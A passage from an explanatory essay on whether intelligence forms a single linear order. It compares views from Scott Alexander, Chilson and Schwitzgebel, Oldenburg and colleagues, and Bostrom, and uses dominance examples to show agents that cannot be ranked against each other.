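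On one view, the word "intelligence" is useful because the abilities it covers are correlated. Scott Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. If scores follow a bell curve, the two parts of the SAT rank about 76% of random pairs of people in the same order, and the two hands about 77%. If the correlations were zero, the figure would be 50%, and Alexander says that people could then fairly abandon the concept of strength.

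Scott Alexander reaches a different conclusion from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, but all three accept that intelligence covers many abilities and that some pairs of minds have no objective order. They disagree about how far the correlations between abilities extend beyond humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that IQ puzzles track a wider set of abilities in at most one species. They expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman skill with surprising failures even within one subject. Alexander points out that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both verbal and mathematical tests, and that GPT-4 beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both.

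Evidence can help settle that disagreement, but it is mixed. AI models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do well on others, partly because newer models do better at everything. Most of Scott Alexander's examples are similar, comparing AI models from different generations and species with very different brains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel focus more on comparing a person and a machine, each much better than the other at something.

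They also differ over what an intelligence explosion requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence can't grow exponentially without a linear order. Scott Alexander in effect answers this kind of worry by imagining a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still, and this makes sense without a complete ranking of people by strength. Likewise, if an AI designs better chips that make it better at designing chips, we need only a measure of chip design ability to describe its improvement. This leaves open whether its other abilities would improve as quickly.

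In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly made a stronger denial, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. That doesn't follow, because Good's ultraintelligent machine, which may be unlikely but is clearly described, would rank above every human under any weighting.

A more thorough denial is that performances by different kinds of agent can't be compared even on one dimension. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this pluralism and contrast it with realism, the view that intelligence is a single universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well on featureless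 ground but would fail badly in a forest. A realist sees this as a solution to the general problem of navigation, while a pluralist denies that ants and people share such a problem and so sees no basis for comparing them.

Oldenburg and colleagues see a drawback to pluralism. If each species counts as intelligent for coping in its own surroundings, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. Pluralism is also hard to apply to two AI models that have answered the same questions for the same user. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as success across goals and environments and allow it to come in degrees, so they are not pluralists in this strict sense.

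Realism doesn't guarantee a single scale either. Oldenburg and colleagues note that there could be a best way to use any given amount of computing power even if not all systems can be put in a linear order. They also describe realists as ranking systems by how closely they approximate the ideal, but this requires a way to measure closeness. The quick learner is closer to perfect play at long horizons and the high earner is closer at short ones, so someone could believe in a single universal capacity and still be unable to say which of the two has more of it.

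### Whether levels of intelligence need a complete order

If every agent has a level of intelligence, and the levels run from lower to higher, then for any two agents, either both are at the same level or one is at a higher level. Taken literally, talk of levels therefore assumes that agents can be completely ordered by intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny.

Much of what people say about levels of intelligence can be restated without this assumption. Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A version without levels is that for any agent and almost any final goal, there could be another agent that has that goal and is at least as good at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This version ranks two agents only when one is at least as good as the other in all three. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering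 goals* points out that some goals are exceptions, such as dying as fast as possible.

Predictions that AI must pass through "human level" on its way to superintelligence assume that humans and AI systems can always be ranked against each other. Suppose humans score 5 on each of two abilities, while three successive AI systems score 2 and 2, 9 and 3, and 10 and 6. Humans outperform the first system on both abilities, and the third outperforms humans on both, but the second is neither above, below, nor equal to humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect a humanlike stage before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

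Dominance could be used to assign each agent a level, by counting the agents in the longest chain of dominance leading up to it, but that level would depend on which other agents were included. In the coin games from the start, Agent Zero would be on level 1, and Agents One and Two, which both dominate it, would be on level 2. Adding the version of Agent One that wins a cent more per round would create a level 3, because it dominates the original. The new agent would be a level above Agent Two, although neither dominates the other.
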